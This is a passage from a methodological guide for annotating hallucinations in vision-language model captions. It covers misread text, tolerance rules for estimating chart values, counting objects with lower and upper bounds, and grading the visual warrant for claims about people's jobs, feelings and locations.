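A model can also misread text that is legible. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models still read "MOTEL" and "PULL" in photographs edited to show "MMOTEL" and "PULLa". An annotator can easily miss such errors, because people also tend to read the word they expect and overlook misspellings.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* with 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters, for instance by scrambling the middle of a word, and then printed the text so that every letter was legible. The altered text was therefore the only correct transcription.

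On the English pages with scrambled words, olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialized in reading documents, got 4.8% of those words wrong. It silently restored the normal spelling in 58.6% of these errors, or nearly 3% of all the scrambled words. Two traditional text-recognition programs, which rely far less on knowledge of language, never did this. Neither did Gemini 3 Flash, so a vision-language model can avoid this error.

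The altered words also led to mistakes elsewhere on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.4% of the words on unaltered pages, but 2.9% of the unaltered words on pages with scrambled words. Annotators who find one silent correction should therefore check the surrounding text too.

Telling a model not to correct anything helps somewhat. In a separate comparison, scrambling raised Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate by 2.0 percentage points with the ordinary instruction and by 1.1 points with the instruction not to correct. But the instruction not to correct also raised the model's error rate on unaltered pages from 0.3% to 0.7%.

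Short words need the closest checking. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read single highlighted words, it restored 8% to 10% of the scrambled words with four to six letters, but none with eight or more. It never restored a word when the researchers replaced all its letters at random. License plates and serial numbers resemble these random strings, so a model misreading them is more likely to have confused similar characters, such as 8 and B, than to have substituted a familiar word.

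Effects were larger in other experiments. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-OCR's performance fell from about 90% to 20% without the help of meaningful language. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) scrambled the characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. With the heaviest scrambling, the median character error rate rose by 11 to 42 percentage points for five vision-language models, and by 3 to 6 points for traditional programs.

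Karamolegkou and colleagues warn that the models may have had more trouble with unfamiliar sequences of characters, rather than ignoring the image and writing what they expected. To investigate, the researchers compared how probable each piece of a model's output was with and without the image, using ordinary Greek pages. olmOCR-2-7B's output depended less on the image when it substituted a wrong but real word than when it confused similar letters. The opposite was true for Qwen3-VL-8B. An annotator who labels a fluent but wrong word false can't tell from the text alone whether the model guessed it or misread it.

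### Why a chart reading is an estimate

If a chart prints "63" above a bar, the number is text and an annotator can check it exactly. Without printed values, the reader has to follow the top of the bar across to the axis and judge where it falls between two marked numbers. On an ordinary axis, the calculation is

value = lowest value on the axis + range of the axis × (height of the bar ÷ height of the axis).

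The precision depends on how many units each pixel represents. The table assumes that a careful reader can place the top of the bar to within 2 pixels.

| Axis | Height of the axis | Units per pixel | Precision of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 400 pixels | 0.25 | ±0.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 pixels | 1 | ±2 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 400 pixels | 2.5 | ±5 |
| 60 to 70 | 400 pixels | 0.025 | ±0.05 |

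Gridlines help because they put a known value close to the bar. A reader who can judge a fifth of the gap between two lines can read to the nearest 2 units if the lines are 10 units apart, but only to the nearest 10 if they are 50 apart. Without gridlines, the reader has to line up the top of the bar with the axis by eye, and bars far from the axis are probably harder to read.

Accuracy also depends on the type of chart. In experiments published in 1984, the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill asked people to judge what percentage one value was of another. People were more accurate when comparing positions along a common scale, as in a simple bar chart, than when comparing lengths or angles. Because the experiments tested comparisons between two marks, the results help in ranking charts by difficulty but not in deciding how far off a reading from an axis may be.

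In *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced CRBench, a benchmark of 2,453 questions about charts without printed values. They accepted answers within 2% of the true value because they had found that people's estimates consistently fell within that margin. But the people who took the benchmark scored only 78.6% under this rule. Their scores were 93.7% on computer-generated line charts, 56.7% on area charts and 52.0% on real charts that combined several types. Some misses may have come from reading the wrong line or color. Even so, the 2% limit seems too strict for many of these charts, and a model that fails it may have read them about as well as a person would.

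### How much error to allow

Most chart benchmarks use a looser limit. *ChartQA*, an influential 2022 benchmark, counts a numeric answer as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value. According to the paper, this margin allows for small errors that may arise when software extracts data from a chart. It was not an estimate of how precisely people can read charts.

The rule remains in use. *ChartAgent* (2025) calls it the standard for questions about charts and lists PlotQA, ChartBench and several other projects that use it. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) applies it to three benchmarks. If y is the true value and ŷ is the model's answer, the answer passes when

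|y − ŷ| ÷ max(|y|, 0.00000001) ≤ 0.05.

The tiny number only prevents division by zero. If the true value is 0, an answer of 0.1 still fails.

Newer benchmarks have corrected some of the rule's flaws. *EvoChart* (2024) allows no error for values printed on the chart and 5% for values that the reader has to estimate. It points out that under the *ChartQA* rule, 2008 would pass when the correct year is 1995. So would any year from 1896 to 2094. *ChartQAPro* (2025) requires an exact match for years but allows a small relative error for other numbers.

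These changes don't fix the main problem with a relative tolerance, which is that it shrinks with the value while the chart stays equally hard to read. Suppose the axis runs from 0 to 100 and a reader places the top of every bar 2 units too high. The last column shows an alternative that allows an error of 2% of the axis range, or 2 units on this chart.

| True value | Reading | Relative error | 5% of the value | 2% of the axis range |
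|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 92 | 2.2% | Pass | Pass |
| 63 | 65 | 3.2% | Pass | Pass |
| 20 | 22 | 10% | Fail | Pass |
| 4 | 6 | 50% | Fail | Pass |
| 0 | 2 | Undefined | Fail | Pass |

The reader made the same mistake each time, but it passes the relative rule only when the true value is at least 40. The rule can be too lenient for tall bars. If a bar ends exactly on the gridline for 90, a reading of 86 is plainly wrong, but it passes because the error is only 4.4%.

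The relative rule works even worse when the axis does not start at zero. For a bar at 63 on an axis from 60 to 70, the rule would accept any answer from 59.85 to 66.15, which covers more than 60% of the visible axis. A tolerance of 2% of the axis range would accept only answers from 62.8 to 63.2.

A tolerance based on the axis has drawbacks too. If one huge bar stretches the axis to 1,000, the tolerance becomes 20 units, so a reading of 4 would count as correct for a bar at 18. That may be a fair judgment of how well the reader used the picture, but it would not satisfy someone who needs the small values. Pie charts have no axis, so they need a separate rule.

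A relative tolerance works better on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. If the axis runs from 1 to 10,000 over 400 pixels, an error of 2 pixels changes any reading by about 5%, whether the true value is 4 or 4,000.

For values estimated from ordinary axes, allowing an error of up to a fixed share of the axis range seems the fairer default. Guideline authors can choose the share by asking several people to read a sample of the charts carefully and measuring how far their readings differ from the data. They should still require exact answers for printed values and years.

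### False precision

Suppose a bar chart's axis runs from 0 to 100%, is only 100 pixels tall, and no values are printed above the bars. One bar ends near 63%, and a careful reader can place it between 61% and 65%. The model outputs "63.4%".

The answer "63.4%" is only partly supported. The chart shows that the value is about 63%, but not whether it is 63.4%, 63.1% or 62.8%. Both tolerance rules would accept either "63.4%" or "about 63%", so a benchmark score will not distinguish between them. An annotator can record the difference with a separate mark for false precision.

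The underlying data may confirm the decimal. In CRBench's computer-generated charts, for example, the reference values come from the code that drew the charts and can be more precise than the picture. If the code gives 63.4, the model's answer is a lucky guess, and annotators should treat it like the one about the blurred dog. If the statistic is well known, the figure may also have come from the model's training data.

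Guidelines can set the acceptable number of digits for each chart. On this small chart, annotators could accept "63%" as an ordinary approximation and mark any decimal as too precise. On the axis from 60 to 70 in the earlier table, a reader can see tenths, so "63.4%" would be reasonable. "Between 60% and 65%" is also true and may describe the evidence better than a single number, although a benchmark that expects one number may reject it.

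### Trends and comparisons

A claim about a trend can be certain even when every value is an estimate. The annotator should judge the claim true if it holds for every set of values that fits the picture, false if it holds for none, and open otherwise. Supervaluationists treat vague words in much the same way, but a chart's bars have exact values that the reader can't see.

Suppose the same small chart shows about 41% in 2021, 48% in 2022, 49% in 2023 and 63% in 2024, each within 2 percentage points.

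| Claim | What the admissible readings allow | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The share rose between 2021 and 2024 | A rise of 18 to 26 points | True |
| The share was highest in 2024 | At least 61% in 2024, at most 51% in any other year | True |
| The share rose every year | Anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 5 between 2022 and 2023 | Open |
| The share grew by more than half from 2021 to 2024 | Growth of 42% to 67% | Open |
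| The share doubled from 2021 to 2024 | Growth of at most 67% | False |

This method can be too cautious about neighboring bars because it treats each reading as a separate estimate. People can also compare two bars directly, and Cleveland and McGill's results suggest they do this well when the bars share a baseline. On this chart, the bars for 2022 and 2023 differ by about 1 pixel, too little to judge, but on a chart 400 pixels tall they would differ by about 4. An annotator who could clearly see that the second bar was taller should then label "The share rose every year" true, even without knowing either value exactly.

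When a bar chart's axis does not start at zero, comparing the heights of the bars gives the wrong ratio between their values. On an axis from 60 to 70, a bar at 65 looks two and a half times as tall as a bar at 62, although its value is only about 5% higher. The claim "sales more than doubled" would therefore be false, and the annotator needs to read the axis to notice.

Some trend claims stay open because their wording is vague. If a model says that the share "rose steadily", more precise values might still not settle whether increases of 7, 1 and 14 points count as steady. The guidelines then need to define "steadily" or accept both answers.

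## Judging counts and quantities

A count such as "There are five cats in this picture" has no correct answer until someone specifies what to count, in which part of the picture, and whether the claim covers only the visible items or everything in the scene.

### What to count, and where

*PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) collects 546 photographs in which mirrors or glass change the apparent number of objects. In one, cats appear in five places. Two are reflections, and one of those shows a cat that is also directly visible, so the scene contains four cats. "Five cats" is correct only as a count of appearances. Readers of a caption will take it as a count of animals, so counting physical objects is the sensible default.

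Annotators have to match each reflection to a directly visible object and count it separately if there is no match, so that a cat visible only in a mirror is still counted. Lu and colleagues count objects behind clear glass but leave out shadows and anything shown on a poster or screen.

The researchers' questions state the unit to count, and with that help people rarely made mistakes. Five participants answered every question about a type of object in a photograph correctly in 96.0% of cases on average, while the best of 40 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did so in 13.4%. The researchers had kept only pictures in which people could count the objects reliably, so annotators will do worse on ordinary photographs. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved from 7.4% to 24.0% when it received all the questions about an object at once. A form with separate fields for objects and reflections may help annotators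 in the same way.

Annotators can disagree about what counts as one unit even when the image has no mirrors. In *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (2024), two annotators counted half a coconut as a whole one, while three followed the instructions and counted it as a half. Some annotators did not count fried eggs as eggs because they saw them as a dish. Dividing the picture into foreground and background didn't always help, since the boundary was sometimes unclear.

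Deciding which objects to count is easier when the region has a drawn border. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) includes questions about the objects inside a marked box or in one quarter of the picture. Guidelines still need a rule for objects that cross the border, such as assigning each object to the region that contains its center.

Projects also treat partly hidden objects differently. Deng and colleagues removed pictures in which it was unclear whether a heavily hidden object should count. AlYabis, AlTuwaim and colleagues (2026), in *HAJJv2-CrowdCount*, kept such pictures but told annotators to leave out anyone partly visible, heavily hidden or too distant to distinguish. Their totals for crowds of pilgrims therefore include only clearly visible people, so a model that correctly counts a man half hidden by his neighbor will appear to have counted one too many.

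### Seeing many without seeing how many

If you glance at a speckled hen, you see that it has many speckles, but you can't say how many. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle raised the problem, and Roderick Chisholm discussed it in a 1942 paper. Futility Closet's *Certainty* (2024) quotes Chisholm as saying the difficulty is that we are "unable to make a reliable judgment about what we do notice." Even if the side facing you has exactly 27 speckles, all in plain view, a glance doesn't justify the claim that there are 27.

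Philosophers disagree about why. Michael Tye holds that we see all the speckles but not each individual one. Fred Dretske holds that we see each one, but that being aware of 27 things differs from being aware that there are 27. Nanay argues in *How speckled is the hen?* (2009) that both can be right, depending on the case, and illustrates this with a flock of geese at four distances. The last column extends the example to captions.

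| The flock | What the viewer sees | What a glance supports |
|---|---|---|
| A dark cloud in the distance | No geese at all; the viewer infers a flock | "Perhaps a flock of birds" |
| A mass of small dots | All the geese, but not each one (Tye) | "Many birds" |
| Separate birds | Each goose, but no definite number (Dretske) | "Many geese" |
| Five geese close by | Each goose and the number | "Five geese" |

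When birds in a photograph appear as dots, annotators have time to enlarge the image and count them one by one, which may turn "many birds" into "27 birds". If the dots merge, annotators cannot get an exact count from the image, however long they look, even though the flock had a definite number of birds.

A judgment of "many" doesn't have to rest on a hidden exact count. *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen* argues that vision routinely provides general information without specific details. A claim of "dozens" can be well supported even when a claim of "42" is not.

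Models also seem to have a range of possible counts rather than a single number. In *Counting Circuits* (2026), researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B a picture and asked whether it contained 0 objects, 1 object and so on up to 100. The model answered yes to a continuous band of numbers. A caption that gives one number from such a band doesn't show how wide the band was. The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) reports that vision-language models are consistently overconfident in their counts.

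### Labeling a count with a range

Annotators can record two numbers instead of one:

1. Write down the unit, the region, and whether the claim covers visible items or all items.
2. Put a dot on every item you are certain of. The number of dots is the lower bound.
3. Put a dot of another color on every doubtful item, including places where one shape may be two items. Adding these dots gives the upper bound.
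4. Apply the test for chart trends: the claim is true if it holds for every number in the range, false if it holds for none, and otherwise open.

Suppose a photograph of a town square clearly shows 38 people, and 7 dark shapes at the back could be people or posts. The range is 38 to 45. Suppose also that, under the guidelines, a plain number means an exact count, "about" means within 10%, and "dozens" means at least 24.

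| Claim about the visible people | Holds for | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "42 people" | 42 | Open, weak warrant |
| "38 people" | 38 | Open, no warrant |
| "About 40 people" | 36 to 44 | Open, strong warrant |
| "Dozens of people" | 24 or more | True |
| "At least 30 people" | 30 or more | True |
| "At least 40 people" | 40 or more | Open, strong warrant |
| "50 people" | 50 | False |
| "Hundreds of people" | 200 or more | False |

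The warrant depends on how likely the doubtful shapes are to be people. If each of the seven independently has an even chance, the probability that exactly four are people is 35/128, or about 27%. "42" is then probably wrong, although it ties with "41" as the best exact guess. "38" is correct only if all seven shapes are posts, which has a probability of less than 1%, but an annotator who counted only the clear figures would have marked it as correct. That label would be right for the claim "38 people are clearly visible".

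"About 40" fails only if all seven shapes are people, so it has strong warrant. A project that wants to accept it outright could define "about" as within 15%. The shapes may not be independent, though. If they are evenly spaced in a row, they are more likely to all be posts, which makes "38" a much better guess.

The scope of the claim can also change the label. "At least 30 people came to the square" is true even though the photograph doesn't show everyone who came, because people outside the frame can only add to the count. "Fewer than 50 people came" is open, because those people may bring the total to 50 or more.

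One score in *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) accepts errors of up to 10% of the true count. The allowed error is rounded down, so an answer must be exact when the true count is below 10. Like the tolerance rules for charts, this score treats "42" and "about 42" alike.

### How well people count

A range accounts for doubt about shapes the annotator noticed, but not for errors from overlooking people or counting them twice, which are common enough to matter.

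In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) paid crowd workers to count the objects in 3,088 AI-generated pictures by clicking on each one. Two people counted every picture, and a third decided when they differed. The first two counts agreed on 50% to 82% of pictures, depending on the set. Workers did better on test pictures assembled from a known number of objects, counting 83% to 100% of them exactly. Some of the disagreement therefore probably came from objects that were hard to separate or recognize, rather than from losing count.

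Some variation remained after the third count. Yue and Vance compared the final counts from two separate studies of 48 pictures, which a model had generated when asked for 12 to 30 objects. The counts differed by about 13% on average, or roughly one object in a picture of eight. Photographs of real objects may be easier to count, since generated objects can be malformed. Even so, a benchmark that accepts only one exact number for a crowded picture will sometimes penalize a model for disagreeing with a count that a second annotator would also have changed.

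AlYabis and colleagues had the same annotator count every frame twice and re-examine it if the totals differed. This can catch a skipped row, but someone who mistakes a shadow for a pilgrim the first time may well do so again. Two annotators are better, and they should compare their dots as well as their totals, because they can reach the same total after marking different people.

For three of the nine videos, annotators started from a detector's output and added the people it had missed. This saves time, but a false detection can stay in the total because annotators tend to accept the detector's suggestions. A detector also cannot supply the upper bound. On the densest video, with about 1,700 people per frame, two of the three automatic counters missed nearly everyone.

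### Existing labels become unreliable as counts rise

Many benchmarks take the correct count from existing object labels. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses COCO-ReM, a version of COCO with corrected outlines and many of the objects that the original labels missed. The researchers noticed that even these labels became less reliable in images with more than 10 objects, so they left a safety margin and restricted their counting questions to images with five or fewer. Neither number is a measured error rate, so a label of 8 is not necessarily reliable.

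The lower limit didn't remove all the errors. Three annotators reviewed every question in the benchmark and still found missed and miscounted objects among the counting questions. Guideline authors should expect similar errors in any dataset whose annotators were drawing boxes rather than trying to count.

Such labels are still useful as lower bounds. If a dataset lists 12 chairs and each box contains one real chair, "at least 12 chairs" is true and "10 chairs" is false. A labeler can only check "14 chairs" by looking at the image.

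Computer-generated scenes avoid the problem because the number of objects is set when the scene is made. Chapus and colleagues made 2,600 videos, each with 5 to 50 cubes or spheres of one color. None of the 16 models they tested gave the exact number more than 27.6% of the time. Each model also tended to give certain numbers, and its accuracy could peak at one of these and fall sharply at the next number up or down. A correct "40" is therefore weak evidence that a model counted. Testing it on similar scenes with 39 and 41 objects would show whether its answers change with the number of objects.

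### Counting behind a cover

In *CAPTURe*, Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can count objects they cannot see. They placed a black box over part of each of 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, and made 1,250 simple pictures of dots and squares. They told models to assume that the pattern continued behind the box.

That assumption determines the label. In one photograph, the visible cans form the top row and left column of a grid three cans high and four wide, and a box covers the other six positions. With the instruction, "12 cans" is true. Without it, the count could be anywhere from 6 to 12, because up to six more cans would fit behind the box. "12 cans" is then open with strong warrant, because the grid suggests 12 but a can may be missing. Pothiraj and colleagues contrast such patterns with a random pile of coins, where the covered area might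 hold as many coins as the rest of the pile or none. An annotator can give a lower bound for the pile but has little basis for a total.

Three students new to the task provided the human baseline on 100 covered pictures of each kind. The table gives the average error on the same pictures.

| | Photographs | Dots and squares |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.79% | 0.92% |
| GPT-4o | 14.09% | 8.40% |
| Average of four models | 26.83% | 15.00% |

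The figures make everyone look more accurate than an ordinary percentage would. If y is the true count and ŷ is the answer, the error is

|y − ŷ| ÷ (|y| + |ŷ|).

The denominator is about twice the true count, so an error of 3.79% means the answer is off by nearly 8%, or almost five objects in a picture of 60. People are much better at this than the models were, but they too should give a range when a cover hides part of a large pattern.

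On the full set of photographs, the four models, all from 2024, had an average error of 21.09% with nothing hidden and 27.37% with the box in place, so most of their error did not come from the box. When GPT-4o received the coordinates of every object as text, its error on the covered photographs fell from 14.75% to 2.93%. CountGD, a program that counts only visible objects, beat all four models on the covered photographs where the researchers could compare them fairly. A total close to the truth therefore doesn't show that a model inferred what was behind the box. Asking for separate counts of visible and hidden objects would make that inference easier to check.

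Later work does not assume that objects form a regular pattern. Arib, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visible Evidence*, warn that inference from patterns may be less reliable in natural scenes, where objects are arranged irregularly. They extended CountGD to estimate what covered areas contain, which reduced its average error by 20% on one test set of artificially covered photographs and by 48% on a set of covered parking lots.

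For those two sets, the correct totals come from the original, uncovered photographs, so an annotator with only the covered picture could not establish them. If such a system reports 50 cars where 40 are visible and a wall hides the rest of the parking lot, the total may be an excellent estimate. But "50 cars" is still open as a claim in a caption, because the picture establishes only that there are at least 40.

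## Judging claims about purpose, emotion, occupation and setting

Captions also describe why people are doing something, how they feel, what their jobs are and which town they are in. A sharper or wider photograph may not settle such claims, even if everyone in the picture is in full view. For example, someone may have to ask a man whether he is a teacher.

Annotators can't reject all these claims, because some have excellent support. They need to judge how far each one goes beyond the picture.

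### A scale of warrant

Flickr30K is a collection of over 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions by crowd workers. One photograph shows a bald man with his arms crossed and a young blond woman, standing indoors and looking at each other. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, Van Miltenburg (2016) points out that only one of the five descriptions keeps to what the picture shows. Another reads "A worker is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture", and a third calls the two "Sonic employees", presumably after the American fast-food chain.

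Suppose that both people are wearing shirts with the chain's logo. Claims about the photograph then range over five levels of warrant.

| Level | Claim | Support in the picture | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly visible | "The man's arms are crossed" | The pose itself | True |
| Recognized by ordinary knowledge | "There are two soap dispensers" | A familiar shape | True |
| Strongly implied | "They work for Sonic" | Matching shirts with the logo | Open, strong warrant |
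| Plausible | "They are talking about work" | Two apparent colleagues face each other | Open, weak warrant |
| Mere speculation | "He is her boss" | Nothing that sets a boss apart from a colleague | Open, no warrant |

The top two levels get the same label because no ordinary alternative remains. A strongly implied claim has ordinary alternatives (two friends could have bought the shirts), but a clue makes them much less likely. With a plausible claim, the clue fits other explanations about as well, since colleagues also talk about films. A speculative claim has no clue in its favor. A claim that the picture rules out, such as "The man is sitting down", is false and does not belong on the scale.

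The scale measures how well the image supports a claim, not how abstract the claim is. Kulvicki argues in *Knowing with images* that images make information at many levels of abstraction immediately available. A photograph of a spaniel shows an animal as directly as it shows a dog, and "animal" is the safer claim.

"He is her boss" may feel better supported than it is, since three of the five writers mentioned a boss or a manager. Van Miltenburg suggests that this reflects a stereotype that the man is more likely to be the manager. An annotator can check by imagining the two people with their poses swapped. If "She is his boss" would then seem less likely, the apparent support came from an expectation about men and women. As with the trousers of the man behind the counter, that expectation would apply to almost any picture, so this picture adds no support for the claim.

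### What people add to pictures

Van Miltenburg sorted the unwarranted inferences in a subset of Flickr30K into six kinds. The last column of the table gives a more cautious claim that the picture would support.

| Kind | Example | More cautious claim |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A manager is scolding a worker | Two people are facing each other |
| Ethnicity | A dark-skinned person is "African-American", even if the picture may come from another country | The person has dark skin |
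| Event | People sitting in a gym are watching a game | People are sitting in a gym |
| Goal | A man is fastening his climbing harness "in order to have some fun" | He is fastening a climbing harness |
| Relation | An older person with children is their parent | An adult is with some children |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop is a graphics designer | A man is in a workshop |

Claims about goals often combine a purpose implied by the action with a motive the action doesn't show. A man fastening a climbing harness is very probably about to climb, so "to go climbing" is strongly implied. Whether he climbs for fun, for a living or to rescue someone is speculation unless the picture contains another clue.

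*Pragmatic factors in image description* (2016) reports that projects collecting image descriptions explicitly tell workers to describe only what they can see, but workers still project their view of the world onto the picture. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found the same habit in Dutch and German. Writers often assumed that a woman with an infant was the mother, and for one photograph, writers in Dutch, German and English all suggested that the woman was a grandmother.

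Collecting several descriptions of each picture helps against unusual guesses, such as one German writer's description of two airline stewards in pantsuits as lesbians, but not against guesses that most writers share. For example, if one of the human-written captions that ALOHa uses for comparison contains "mother", ALOHa will accept "mother" from the model too.

Some bias also shows only when someone compares many captions. Van Miltenburg searched Flickr30K for phrases such as "Asian baby" and found them in the captions of 3 of 66 pictures of Asian babies, 4 of 36 pictures of black babies and only 5 of 504 pictures of white babies. Each of these phrases may be true, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the pattern.

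In *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes*, Hessel, Hwang and colleagues (2022) asked for inferences instead of discouraging them. For their dataset, Sherlock, crowd workers drew boxes around clues in 103,000 images and wrote what each clue suggested, producing 363,000 pairs of clues and inferences. The workers rated 31% of their inferences as definitely correct, 51% as likely and 18% as possible.

Hessel and colleagues note that even inferences labeled "definitely" nearly always go beyond what the clue proves. In one pair, wet pavement suggests recent rain, but a street-cleaning truck would also leave the pavement wet. An annotator's confidence is therefore not enough to label an open claim true.

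The same kind of clue can also support different conclusions in different images. In Sherlock, a nametag in one image suggests that the woman wearing it works there, while nametags in another suggest that the people wearing them do not know each other. Annotators have to consider the rest of the scene before deciding what a clue supports.

People seem to be better at finding the clue than at rating its strength. Hessel and colleagues had people rate sets of ten inferences about the same part of a picture. Agreement was 42.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, which means that people put about 71% of the compared pairs in the same order, against 50% by chance. The task was hard because an AI model had selected inferences that all seemed plausible. In a separate test on 101 images, one person matched inferences to the boxes they came from with 92.3% accuracy, against about 30%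 by chance. The two tests are not directly comparable, but they are a reason to ask annotators for the clue first and its strength second.

### Where seeing ends and inferring begins

Many guidelines tell annotators to accept only what is visible. How much that includes depends on one's theory of pictures and of perception.

The art historian Erwin Panofsky distinguished three levels of meaning. *Access to Iconographical Research Collections* (Markey, 1988) explains them with Leonardo's *Last Supper*. At the first level, the painting shows thirteen men eating and talking around a table. At the second, it shows Christ's last supper with his disciples. At the third, it is evidence about Leonardo's personality or the Italian High Renaissance. A viewer needs only everyday experience for the first level, but has to know particular stories and customs for the second.

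Panofsky's scheme suggests that guidelines should specify what knowledge annotators may use, such as everyday experience and familiarity with world-famous landmarks. Panofsky put expressive qualities at the first level, so "The man looks upset" could count as a description of his face and posture. "He is upset" is a further claim about how he feels, since an actor could look the same without being upset.

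Getty's *Subject Matter*, a guide for people who catalog art, simplifies these levels into instructions. It recommends asking who, what, when and where, but not why. A sensible default for captions is also to leave out purpose unless a specific clue supports it.

Everyday experience varies between cultures, however. *Describing art* argues that Panofsky's model suits Western academic art but ignores or misrepresents work from other eras and cultures. Annotators who each rely on what they consider ordinary knowledge may also disagree. A photograph of a family dressed in white may suggest a wedding to one and a funeral to another, because mourners wear white in parts of Asia.

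Librarians make a related distinction between what a picture is "of" and what it is "about". In *Subject Access to Art Images*, Layne describes the "of" side as a range from generic to specific. For example, the same photograph is of a religious building, a cathedral and Wells Cathedral. An annotator can accept increasingly specific terms as long as the picture supports them, and label anything more specific as open.

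What a picture is "about" can depend on the viewer's background. Layne asks whether the photograph of the cathedral is about peace, timelessness or oppressive severity. Looking more closely would not settle that, so guidelines should keep such interpretations out of the hallucination rate or give them a separate label, as M-HalDetect did with "Analysis". "The man is lonely" differs from "The photograph conveys loneliness" because the man either is lonely or isn't, so the claim about him belongs on the scale of warrant.

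Some philosophers think pictures themselves contain much less than any of this. Roth's *Haugeland on Representational Genera* summarizes John Haugeland's view that the "skeletal content" of a photograph is only a pattern of light from some viewpoint. On this view, a silhouette of the Earth does not identify a planet or roundness, and viewers add both from what they know.

John Kulvicki's "bare bones" content is similarly thin. Hopkins (2023), in *Design & Syntax in Pictures*, describes it as a flat arrangement of colored light, without solid shapes or the colors of surfaces. A white wall in pink light and a pink wall in white light can therefore have the same bare-bones content. So can a scene and a photograph of it. The objects and surfaces that people ordinarily see in a picture belong to its fleshed-out content.

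Annotators always use some background knowledge, so guidelines have to specify how much is allowed in addition to any rule about accepting "only what is in the image." Taken strictly, that rule would exclude even "The coat is red," and nearly every caption would consist of hallucinations.

Hopkins doubts that the marks on a picture systematically determine what it shows. In a well-known checkerboard illusion, two squares are printed in the same gray, but one looks darker because the other seems to lie in shadow. Hopkins favors theories in which a picture's content depends on how suitable viewers respond to it. A guideline author who agrees still has to decide who counts as a suitable viewer, which is difficult when annotators know different things.

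Philosophers also disagree about which properties we can perceive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception*, some, including Susanna Siegel, hold that we can perceive high-level properties, such as what kind of thing something is or what someone is feeling. Others, including Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, limit visual experience to low-level properties such as color, shape and depth. On their view, we see a face with a certain shape and judge that the person is sad.

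One argument for the richer view is that a page of text looks different after you have learned the language, even though the ink has not changed. Brian O'Shaughnessy argued against this view that visual experience follows in a lawlike way from what reaches the retina, and that the viewer's knowledge does not affect this process. Philosophers also disagree about whether we ever see one event cause another or only see one follow the other. A single photograph doesn't even show the order of events, so annotators should treat "because" as a separate claim.

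On Siegel's view, an annotator who reports seeing that a man is sad may be describing the experience accurately, while on Dretske and Tye's view the annotator has made a quick inference. The label should be the same either way, because experiences and inferences can both be wrong. Asking "Can you see it?" is therefore less useful than asking which visible feature supports the claim and what else could explain that feature.

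In an example from Charles Travis, you see Sid and Pia touch hands at the dinner table and take them to be lovers. Travis holds that the experience presents you only with their hands touching, and that you supply the interpretation that they are lovers. In a caption, "Their hands are touching" would be true, while "They are having an affair" would be open, with little or no warrant.

### Testing the SHEEP rule on harder cases

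The SHEEP guidelines from August 2026 offer a practical rule. Mickus and colleagues told annotators to accept plausible inferences from the picture, but to mark new facts that they could not verify from it. Besides the beach in Thailand and the street in Paris, the guidelines discuss two claims about people:

- **"The man is a teacher."** Annotators mark "teacher" unless the picture makes it very clear, for example because the man is standing in front of a classroom of students.
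- **"He looks sad because he lost his job."** Annotators accept this if his face and posture look sad and the picture connects this to a lost job, for instance through a termination notice or office belongings going into a box.

These examples allow some claims that the image strongly implies but does not settle. A man in front of a class, for instance, could be a visiting parent. The guidelines therefore use "plausible" for inferences closer to "strongly implied" on the scale above, where a plausible claim has much weaker support.

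The examples are easy to apply at the extremes. The table tests the rule on pictures that fall between them.

| Claim | What the picture shows | Ordinary alternatives | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a beach in Thailand" | Sand and palm trees | Many tropical countries | Mere speculation |
| "This is a beach in Thailand" | The same beach with wooden long-tail boats | A neighboring country | Plausible or strongly implied |
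| "This is a beach in Thailand" | An official sign with the name of a Thai beach | None | Recognized |
| "He is a teacher" | A man at a whiteboard, with adults around a table | A manager or a consultant | Plausible |
| "He is a teacher" | A man at a whiteboard, with rows of children | A visiting parent | Strongly implied |
| "He lost his job" | A sad man with a box of office belongings | Retirement or a new job | Plausible |
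| "He lost his job" | The same man with a termination notice on top of the box | A colleague's notice | Strongly implied |

The man with the box but no notice is a difficult case for SHEEP annotators because the guidelines list the notice and the packing as clues without specifying whether one is enough. The box alone is too weak a clue under the scale, since people also pack their belongings when they retire.

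The sentence about the lost job also contains three claims: the man looks sad, he lost his job, and he is sad because he lost it. The notice supports the second claim much better than the third, because a man who has just lost his job may be sad about something else. If annotators judge the whole sentence at once, the strong evidence for the first two claims can keep them from noticing that the evidence for the third is weaker.

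Whether a guess about a place counts as a hallucination also depends on what annotators can consult besides the image. In *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Rawte, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), four annotators checked captions of news photographs and could also read the news post that accompanied each picture. One model placed a rocky coast in Brittany, France, when it was in Newfoundland, Canada. An annotator who has the post can label that claim false, but one who has only the photograph might only be able to label it open, with no warrant.

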